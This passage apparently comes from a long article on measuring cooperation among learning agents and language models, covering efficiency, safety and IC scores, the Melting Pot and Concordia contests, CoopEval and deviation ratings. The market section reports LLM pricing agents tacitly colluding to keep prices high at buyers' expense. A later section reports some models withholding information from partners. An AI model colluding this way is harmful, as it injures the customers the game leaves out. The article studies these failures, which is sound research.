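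Bob therefore has to be designed around Alice's algorithm. For some of Alice's algorithms, no computer program could carry out Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether an algorithm could succeed with every partner that a program can implement. They suggest considering only partners that have some reason to adapt as they do, such as a partner whose strategy is the simplest best response to its beliefs about Alice.

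The theorem rules out an agent that can learn to cooperate with every partner willing to forgive it, but it does not limit the three scores. Efficiency requires an agent to do well with its own copy, whose behaviour its designer knows, and the other two scores use fixed partners. TFT comes close to perfect scores in a noise-free prisoner's dilemma without learning anything about its partner. An agent can have three excellent scores and still fail with a partner willing to forgive it.

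### Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem

A famous result in economics also sounds as if it should limit the three measures. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller who owns an item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. If the two ranges overlap, no trading rule can have all four of these properties:

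- **Efficiency:** The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- **Incentive compatibility:** Reporting their true value is each side's best choice, at least in the Bayesian sense.
- **Voluntary participation:** Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- **Balanced budget:** The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A fixed price of 50 has the last three properties, but a seller who values the item at 60 won't trade with a buyer who values it at 80. Another rule charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Under this rule, both do best by telling the truth, and every worthwhile trade happens. But in this example the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 80, so somebody else must provide the other 20. Averaged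 over all pairs, including those that don't trade, the subsidy is about 16.7. Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, and achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

The theorem depends on private information, because buyers can gain by understating their values and sellers by overstating theirs. Its incentive compatibility concerns truthful reporting, whereas the IC score concerns cooperation in games where the payoffs are usually known. TFT doesn't require its partner to report anything, so its near-perfect scores don't contradict the theorem. The theorem would become relevant if agents first had to find out how much cooperation was worth to each of them. For example, in a version of Coins where only a coin's owner knew how much its loss would hurt, each player would have a reason to exaggerate that harm.

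### Combining the scores

Researchers can report the three scores separately or use them to choose among policies. One way to narrow the choice is to keep only the policies on the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other tested policy scores at least as high on all three measures and higher on at least one. This often eliminates few policies. For example, when generous TFT policies are compared only with each other at a mistake rate of 1%, every value of g is on the front, because raising g increases efficiency but lowers the other two scores.

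All four agents in the Stag Hunt table are also on the front. ARCTIC without starting capital is on it only because it loses a quarter of a point less to a defector over 100 rounds, even though it earns 46 points less with a copy of itself. A front therefore needs margins of error, or a tiny difference in one score can keep a poor policy on it.

A weighted sum always produces a ranking, but the weights need a justification. Even equal weights need one, because they penalise cooperation with defectors twice, through both safety and IC. For generous TFT with 1% mistakes, the equally weighted sum of the three normalised scores is highest when g is about 0.03, although raising g to 0.1 would increase normalised efficiency from 0.88 to 0.95.

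The weights on efficiency and safety can come from the mix of partners an agent expects to meet. If a share p of them are copies of the agent and the rest are defectors, its average return is p times what it earns with a copy plus (1 − p) times what it earns against a defector. In the Stag Hunt results, the ordinary learner is the best choice if p is above about 48%, defecting is best if p is below about 1%, and ARCTIC with starting capital is best in between. ARCTIC without starting capital is never the best choice.

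The IC score doesn't fit into this sum because it measures the partner's return instead of the agent's. The partner's return affects the agent only if partners change their behaviour in response to what they earn, and the size of that effect depends on how well they learn. Unless a researcher can estimate the effect, it is better to report the IC score separately, or to set a minimum IC score and compare the policies that meet it.

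## Which partners to test against

Suppose that a policy called Handshake opens every match with the same three moves: cooperate, defect, cooperate. If its partner makes the same moves, Handshake treats it as a copy and cooperates from round four on. It defects on everyone else. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, its scores are:

- **Efficiency:** 28. Two copies earn 3 + 1 + 3 during the code and 7 × 3 afterwards.
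- **Safety:** −2. Against a constant defector, Handshake earns 0 + 1 + 0 during the code and 7 × 1 afterwards. That makes 8, where a defector would have earned 10.
- **IC:** −12. A partner that always cooperates earns 3 + 0 + 3 and then nothing, while a constant defector earns 5 + 1 + 5 and then 7 × 1, or 18.

Handshake ranks just below tit-for-tat (TFT) on self-play efficiency. TFT earns 30 with a copy of itself but only 14 against Handshake. Because Handshake cooperates well with its own copies but behaves almost like a defector with other policies, its average return depends on how often it meets each. For any policy X, the average return is the sum of w(Y) × S₁(X, Y) over all partners Y, where w(Y) is the share of matches played against Y. Measuring efficiency means putting all the weight on X itself, and measuring safety means putting it all on D.

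Testing against fixed C and D policies shows how a policy fares with the two most extreme partners. The test takes little compute, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. It works in this case because the IC score exposes Handshake. But policies such as Gullible and tit-for-two-tats do well against both extremes and badly against partners in between. A designer who knows the test partners can also build a policy to suit them.

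### Partners the designer has never seen

Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the main challenges of multi-agent learning. An agent has to reciprocate with like-minded strangers, resist the others, and adapt when a group's conventions differ from its own. DeepMind built Melting Pot to measure how well agents do this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios.

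Each scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) combines a game with a "background population" of other agents. The agents under test can practise the game without limit, but they never meet the background population before the test. Most of the players come from the population under test in resident mode and from the background population in visitor mode.

The two modes can give very different results. Suppose eight players each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every other player. Seven Handshake players visited by one constant defector average 25.1 points a match, not far below the 27 that seven TFT players would average. A single Handshake player visiting seven TFT players averages only 19, while a TFT player in its place would average 30. But if the seven hosts cooperate unconditionally, Handshake averages 46 and TFT 30. Testing with held-out partners therefore penalises exploitation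 only if some of them retaliate or if the score includes what the partners earn.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked entries solely by the submitted agents' average return. Twenty-three teams entered agents for four games with 7 to 16 players, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The final test used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams scored higher than the best earlier baseline.

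At least one of the top six teams used a handshake. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes that team's agents for Territory: Rooms, a game in which players claim walls and can zap each other. The agents began by turning and firing their claiming beams in a set sequence. If a neighbour did not do the same, they treated it as an outsider and tried to seize its walls and zap it. The team wrote these rules by hand, with a separate set for each game. It could not have known the test partners, but it knew the games and knew that the test would mix its agents with strangers.

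In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest by estimating each entry's social abilities. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at certain kinds of cooperation. The estimates depend on how people had labelled the scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues recommend improving those labels. Still, their analysis gives good reason to doubt that the contest ranked entries by how well they cooperated.

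A later contest applied the same design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes 25 teams whose agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, agree on a pub, and play social dilemmas on a reality show. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the program around it, including the memory and prompts. In the final phase, the best entries also served as partners for one another.

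The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants also reported that their agents had done much better in the development phase, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the scenarios they knew. The top of the ranking was fairly solid, since four ranking methods produced the same top three. But results from a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do in these scenarios.

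### Groups with their own conventions

Can an agent cooperate with strangers if it knows only that they are sensible and get along with each other? Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, prove that this is not enough. They study two-player repeated games in which each player's payoffs depend on a private "type", and they assume two things about the population:

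- **Consistent:** Each member has low external regret, whatever its partner does.
- **Compatible:** As Powers and Shoham required of two copies, any two members do about as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game that no other Pareto-dominates.

In one example, two surgeons, one experienced and one not, can each work at a fast, balanced or cautious pace. If both choose the balanced pace, each gets a payoff of 6, and neither gains by changing pace alone. If both choose the cautious pace, which is also an equilibrium, each gets 7. Two surgeons who settle on the balanced pace are consistent but not compatible, because both would do better in the cautious equilibrium.

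Members of a population can be consistent with everyone and compatible with each other by using a handshake. They signal their types through their opening moves, then play the equilibrium they have agreed on for that pair of types. If a partner's opening fits no known signal, they switch permanently to a rule with low external regret. However, a stranger who doesn't know the signals may never get the cooperation that members give each other.

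The members also have to guard against impostors. An impostor that plays Handshake's code and then defects earns 7 + 7 × 5 = 42 points over ten rounds, while Handshake earns 7. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' agents track their regret after the handshake and stop cooperating if it rises too far.

A newcomer needs more information, and the obvious source is a record of members playing each other. Copying their behaviour for the whole match takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the match's length, because the newcomer has to learn a response to every possible history. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose "imitate then commit", in which the newcomer copies a typical member only for a short opening, works out its partner's type, and then settles on a strategy that suits that type. They prove that this can take far fewer examples.

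The result applies more to conventions than to social dilemmas, since two constant defectors in the prisoner's dilemma also count as consistent and compatible. But it shows that testing an agent with strangers partly tests whether it knows their conventions. An agent that fails with one population may be uncooperative, or it may never have seen that population's conventions.

### Averages, selection and copies

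When researchers have several policies and no reason to prefer some partners over others, they can match every policy with every other and with itself. For Handshake and three familiar policies, the returns over ten rounds are:

| Policy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against TFT | Against Handshake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
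| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 | 14 |
| Handshake | 46 | 8 | 19 | 28 |

A round-robin average measures how well a policy would do if each of these partners were equally likely. Handshake wins with 25.25 points, ahead of always-defect with 23 and TFT with 20.75. Adding two more copies of TFT introduces no new behaviour, but it puts TFT first with 23.8 points to Handshake's 23.2.

Equal shares are also unlikely to last if users can see which policies earn more. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, asks what would happen if users kept moving toward the better earners. In one common version, each policy's share of the population is multiplied at every step by

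exp(η × its average return against the current population),

where η sets the speed of change, and all shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. Starting from equal shares of the four policies, Handshake takes over completely. Unconditional cooperators decline fastest at first, and each gain in Handshake's share makes the code more useful to those who know it. Starting instead with the two extra copies of TFT, the population ends up as TFT players and a smaller number of unconditional cooperators. Both final populations are stable against small numbers of Handshake or TFT players coming from the other, so the starting mix decides which one appears.

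*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating that does not change when copies of a policy are added. Some earlier ratings had this property, but only in two-player zero-sum games. One is Nash averaging, which scores each policy against a particular equilibrium mix of opponents. Elo, the rating used in chess, is also designed for two-player zero-sum games, but it does change when copies are added.

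Deviation ratings treat the choice of policy as a game between users. A plan assigns each user a policy, possibly by drawing lots for all of them together. If a user ignores the plan and always uses policy a′, the change in its average return is

δ(a′) = Σ σ(a) × [G(a′, a₋) − G(a)],

where σ(a) is the probability that the plan picks the combination a, G is the user's return, and a₋ is what the others use. A plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if δ is never positive, so that nobody gains by committing to one policy in advance. The method looks for the plan that makes the largest δ as low as possible. The δ of each policy that sets this limit becomes its rating, and the method repeats the search for the rest.

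For the four policies above, the best plan has both users play TFT with probability 0.56 and both play Handshake with probability 0.44. A user who always plays TFT loses 28 − 14 = 14 points whenever the other plays Handshake, or 6.16 on average. A user who always plays Handshake loses 30 − 19 = 11 points whenever the other plays TFT, also 6.16 on average.

| Policy | Round-robin average | With two extra copies of TFT | Return against the final population (equal start) | Deviation rating |
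|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 16.5 | 21.0 | 6 | −9.68 |
| Always defect | 23.0 | 20.0 | 18 | −13.36 |
| TFT | 20.8 | 23.8 | 14 | −6.16 |
| Handshake | 25.3 | 23.2 | 28 | −6.16 |

The deviation rating measures how little a user would lose by committing to a policy when everyone else follows the most stable plan. It ranks always-defect last because neither half of the plan rewards defectors, even though that policy has the second-highest average in the original field. It also ties TFT with Handshake because each is a convention that nobody gains by abandoning unilaterally. The rating does not reflect that TFT cooperates with strangers and Handshake does not.

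### CoopEval: six language models and four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used all three of these methods on language models. They point out that games with mixed motives have no independent standard of performance, only performance relative to a population. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points, and the models played four games:

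- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.
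- **Public goods game:** Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A player who contributes gets back only half a point from its own contribution.

The models played each game once as it stands, and again with several mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
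- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players may hand their decision to a mediator, which acts according to who else has done so. The models propose mediators and vote on them.
- **Contracts:** The models propose and vote on payments tied to each player's action. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

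The table gives the average payoff across all pairings (or groups of three), scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the population's average payoff after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Tewolde and colleagues did not calculate this for reputation because partners change too often to construct a payoff table.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
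|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and replicator dynamics drove it out, so the average fell further.

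Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if future rounds matter enough, though they prove only a weaker version for the simpler kind of reputation. The large gaps between the mechanisms therefore come from how the models played. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's dilemma, all models except the Gemini ones defected at least half the time in the first round, before anyone had a reputation to respond to.

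Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection had the opposite effect to the one it had without a mechanism. Models that adapted well to a mechanism earned more, spread, and met each other more often, until almost everyone cooperated. So the ranking of mechanisms depends on the population. Contracts did much better than repetition in a mixed group, but the difference nearly disappeared after selection. Repetition might still fail in other populations, because the dynamics only changed the shares of six fixed models and never introduced a new one that exploited the survivors. Ng and Shen (2026) added hostile agents to a simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, and mediation held up best.

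The two Gemini models did best overall on all three metrics. Including both is a good reason to use deviation ratings, since two versions of one model may behave much like copies.

### When a model's rank reverses

A model can also rank high only because of who else is in the population. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, and the second-lowest after replicator dynamics. The averages over three repeats show a milder change:

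| Public goods with contracts | Equal population | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.78 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.64 ± 0.15 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.61 ± 0.17 | 1.46 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.50 ± 0.01 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 ± 0.02 | 1.36 ± 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 ± 0.62 | 1.15 ± 0.35 |

If everyone contributes, each player earns 1.5, and contracts only move points between players. Qwen's 1.78 must therefore include points that other players lost. Those points probably came mainly from Claude, since it averaged less than the 1.0 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. As generous partners became rarer, Qwen lost its advantage and fell to third. The wide margins of error for Claude and Qwen make the order in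 the equal population uncertain, but a score above 1.5 can't last in a population where everyone earns the same.

Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, helps to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Hunting the stag together earns each player 5, and the only reason to hunt the hare instead is the risk that the other player will hunt it. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o averaged 3.25 and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.42. These averages could reflect either caution about that risk or poor play.

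The results with contracts are harder to attribute to fear, because a contract can compensate a player whose partner hunts the hare. GPT-4o and Qwen still averaged only 3.53 each with contracts, down from 4.38 and 4.94 with simple repetition, while Claude averaged 4.75 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen most likely had trouble understanding or designing the contracts. The same lack of skill may partly explain low scores in the other games, so a benchmark should include at least one game in which cooperation requires no sacrifice.

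All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the ranking of models is already out of date. The ranking of mechanisms may also change, especially for reputation, where the models performed far below what the theory allows.

### What agents know about their partners

Handshake uses three rounds to find out whether its partner is a copy. Researchers can also tell an agent how similar its partner is. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine mostly newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated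 at 100%.

Many of the models reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice as they did. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the partner makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when b is above 1/2. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − b, defecting earns b + 3(1 − b), and cooperation is better only when b is above 3/4. The models switched at points roughly between 1/2 and 3/4.

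This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini treated its partner's decision as separate from its own and defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never cooperated at 100% similarity.

A similarity signal could affect cooperation even when it carried no information about the partner. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. The same pair of models can therefore look cooperative or uncooperative depending on one sentence in the prompt. Telling an agent that it is playing a copy of itself, rather than leaving the partner's identity open, changes what the test measures, even if the partner is a copy in both cases.

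### Runs, error bars and the payoff table

Uncertainty in these scores comes from several sources, and repeating one part of an experiment reduces only one of them. Running more matches between the same two trained policies reduces the effect of luck in play, but doesn't show how the results would change with a different training seed. Agents from separate training runs of one algorithm can learn different conventions, as the LOLA agents did in the concert game. Measuring this variation requires several independent training runs, with cross-play between them.

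Suppose a policy's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.9, so a gap of less than about 4 points between two policies could easily be chance. Many reported differences in learned agents' safety scores are smaller than this, relative to the variation between runs.

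Safety and IC scores have an extra source of error because each is a difference between two measured returns. If both returns have a standard error of 1 and the errors are independent, the score has a standard error of about 1.4. Running both pairings with the same random events in the environment usually reduces this error. S₁(D, D) is the same in every safety score, so an error in it raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount. This can make every policy look safer than defection, but it can't change how the policies rank.

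The choice of partners and games adds uncertainty that more runs cannot remove. In the Melting Pot contest, Trivedi and colleagues ran each final entry for 80 episodes per scenario and found little overlap between the top teams' 95% confidence intervals. The teams' ranking also held when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes. This is good evidence for the ranking on those 51 scenarios, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold with new background agents. The Concordia average of 0.426 has a standard error of 0.005, but it comes from only 14 held-out scenarios.

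Readers also need to know what an error bar covers. CoopEval's overall average for repetition is 0.59 ± 0.14. The margin matches the standard error of the four games' averages, which range from 0.33 to 0.89, so it mostly reflects differences between games. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models three times and warn that results for individual combinations may not be statistically significant. Kundu and colleagues took 10 samples for each decision, so the standard error of Claude Haiku's 70% could be as large as 15 percentage points.

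The length of the match has to agree with what the agents were told. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told the models that each round would be followed by another with probability 0.8. Stopping at random would have made the results noisy, so they always ran 15 rounds and gave each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before. Leaving out the rounds after the 15th changes a payoff by at most about 4% of the game's payoff range. A plain average over the 15 rounds would have given the later rounds too much weight for the game described to the models.

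The most useful thing to publish is the whole payoff table, with both players' returns for every pairing, the number of training runs and matches behind each figure, and the spread between runs. From the 16 returns in the Handshake example, a reader can calculate efficiency, safety, IC and the deviation ratings, try a different mix of partners, or run replicator dynamics from another starting point. None of this is possible from a ranking or from the three scores alone. Readers can also use a full table to find mistakes. For example, the match returns in Lerer and Peysakhovich's appendix don't agree with their summary scores for Pong. If the trained policies are available too, later researchers can add a row and a column for each new partner without repeating the original training.

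## When a high score is not cooperation

Suppose that a policy scores well on efficiency, safety and incentive compatibility (IC), over many runs and with narrow margins of error. To conclude that it is cooperative in the everyday sense, a researcher also has to assume three things:

- The players' rewards cover everyone whom the game affects.
- The result comes from a disposition to cooperate, and not from a central plan or a mistake.
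- The score still means the same thing after someone has optimised for it.

Published experiments contradict each of these assumptions.

### People whom the rewards leave out

In a simple pricing game, two shops sell the same product and choose a high or low price every week. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. These are Axelrod's payoffs, with a high price as cooperation. Over ten weeks, a shop that plays tit-for-tat (TFT) therefore scores 30 for efficiency, −1 for safety and 16 for IC, as TFT did in the ten-round game.

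The shops' customers are not players, so none of these scores includes them. Suppose that high prices cost the buyers 6 a week:

| | Both prices low | Both prices high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Shop 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Buyers | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | −2 |

The shops cooperate at the buyers' expense, and a good IC score makes this worse for the buyers. A shop that always charged the high price would have an IC score of −20. Its rival would undercut it, and buyers would pay less. A shop that plays TFT gives its rival no reason to undercut it, so buyers keep paying the high price.

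*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers and a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05. Raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 increases the sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per period. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, buyers lose 0.66 in surplus, so the combined surplus of buyers and sellers falls by 0.18. The sellers still face a dilemma among themselves, because one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

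The obvious fix is to count the buyers as players. Low prices then give the higher total payoff, so they become the cooperative outcome, and the shop that looked cooperative now counts as a defector. But this works only if the researcher knows whom the game affects and can measure what they lose.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Programs can learn such policies without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The sellers could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically charged somewhat less than a monopolist would, but far more than the competitive price. They also behaved in a way Axelrod would have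 called provokable and forgiving: if one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Economists use the term only when sellers keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. The IC score measures something very close to this, so in a market, a high IC score is as much a sign of collusion as of cooperation.

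The efficiency score has a similar double meaning. Lee measures collusion with an index that Calvano and colleagues introduced:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This is the normalised efficiency score, with monopoly pricing as C and competitive pricing as D. Researchers who study cooperation want this score to be high, while those who study markets want it to be low.

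Language models reach high prices much faster than Q-learning does. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two copies of GPT-4 that set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of colluding. One version of the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

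Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation affected prices. They reset finished runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that the fear affects the price. A later version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

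Sellers can harm buyers without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of two goods to supply and divided the market, each withdrawing from the good that the other could make more cheaply. The two firms would score well on efficiency for dividing the work this way, although buyers of each good would have one fewer seller to choose from. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another case, in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

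Lee compared the cheapest current models from four companies. When the same model ran all four firms, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too few people buy. Competition can also produce a low efficiency score for the sellers, so a low score doesn't guarantee that buyers are doing well.

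In markets that mixed the models, Gemini opened with the highest price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, so its rivals had good reason to undercut it. Self-play among four copies of Gemini would not reveal this incentive.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that it also depends on how a firm deploys the model. Agents that set a price every period, after seeing the full record of recent prices, kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Other agents, which saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods, moved toward the competitive price. The two findings are compatible because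 Lee varied the model and kept the deployment fixed. A score for one deployment of a model is therefore weak evidence about another.

Researchers also disagree about how easily instructions can prevent the problem. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prompting agents to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost. But *Institutional AI* studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, a written ban did not reduce collusion in that setting, while outside enforcement did.

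All of these markets are simulations. For evidence from real markets, Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing firms, profit margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the experiments, though it does not show which pricing strategies the software used.

### High scores without a disposition to cooperate

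Two sellers may also keep prices high because neither has learned that undercutting pays. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this spurious collusion. The paper studied two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and that buyers will purchase at any price up to 2. Sellers without memory cannot punish a price cut, so they have no strategic reason to charge more than the lowest profitable price. Sellers that experimented at random learned this and ended up at about 1.07. Others began with far too optimistic estimates of what each price would earn, tried each one until it earned less than they expected, and settled on much higher prices.

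Genuine collusion appeared when sellers that experimented at random could remember the previous round and gave enough weight to the future. They earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion by forcing one seller to cut its price. Only the genuine colluders punished the cut.

The IC score could miss this difference. Suppose two sellers without memory settle on a price of 1.50 and split the market, each earning 0.25. If always charging 1.50 counts as cooperating and always charging 1.07 counts as defecting, the defector wins every customer but earns only 0.07. The IC score is then +0.18 per round, although neither seller would punish a price cut. A rival that charged 1.40 would earn 0.40 instead of 0.25. To find that more profitable price, a researcher has to train a partner to look for the best reply, as Lerer and Peysakhovich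 did in Coins.

Bichler and colleagues found what may be another case of high prices by mistake. One of their standard learning programs, UCB, uses only its own past profits and tries prices whose profits are still uncertain. Two copies of UCB were still charging close to the highest allowed price after ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices.

A central planner can also produce a high score. In Gallego's Clean-up experiments, a language model writes one program for all ten agents. The program receives each agent's number, so it can send some agents to clean the river and others to pick apples. Gallego's later paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, calls the resulting cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality".

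Such a plan can be far from an equilibrium. In that paper, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and selected for the highest total earned 3.20 per step, but the worst-off agent lost 211 points on average over the 1,000 steps. That agent could have finished with 0 by standing still the whole time, unless the others fined it, so an agent that cared about its own reward would not have followed the program.

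Such a plan is fine if one owner controls all ten agents, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation once an agent with a different owner joins. Self-play cannot test what happens then, because every agent runs the same program. Replacing one agent with a defector, as the IC formula requires, would at least show whether the program protects its cooperators.

### Low scores from lack of skill

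The opposite mistake is to read a low score as unwillingness to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) presents a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a language model each hold some pieces of information and need other pieces to finish their tasks. An agent can ask for what it lacks and send what others ask for, and it keeps whatever it sends. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

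The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate willingness from skill. In one condition, software makes all the requests, so agents mainly have to answer them. In the other, software answers every request, so agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table shows the number of finished tasks as a percentage of the number achieved by perfect play.

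| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both do badly in normal play, for opposite reasons. Flash shares readily but is poor at asking for what it needs, while o3 is good at asking but does not send enough.

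The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold information, yet it answered 95% of requests in normal play. Its score fell from 50 to 17 only when software started making the requests. The model may have been unable to handle so many automatic requests, which would be a lack of skill rather than withholding. The evidence that o3 withholds information is stronger, because it answered only 60% of requests in normal play.

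The researchers also found that a small payment for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit step-by-step rules roughly doubled the output of models that lacked skill. These results support the distinction between withholding information and lacking skill, even if the label for o3-mini is doubtful. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. The Stag Hunt check in CoopEval served a similar purpose.

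### When the score becomes the target

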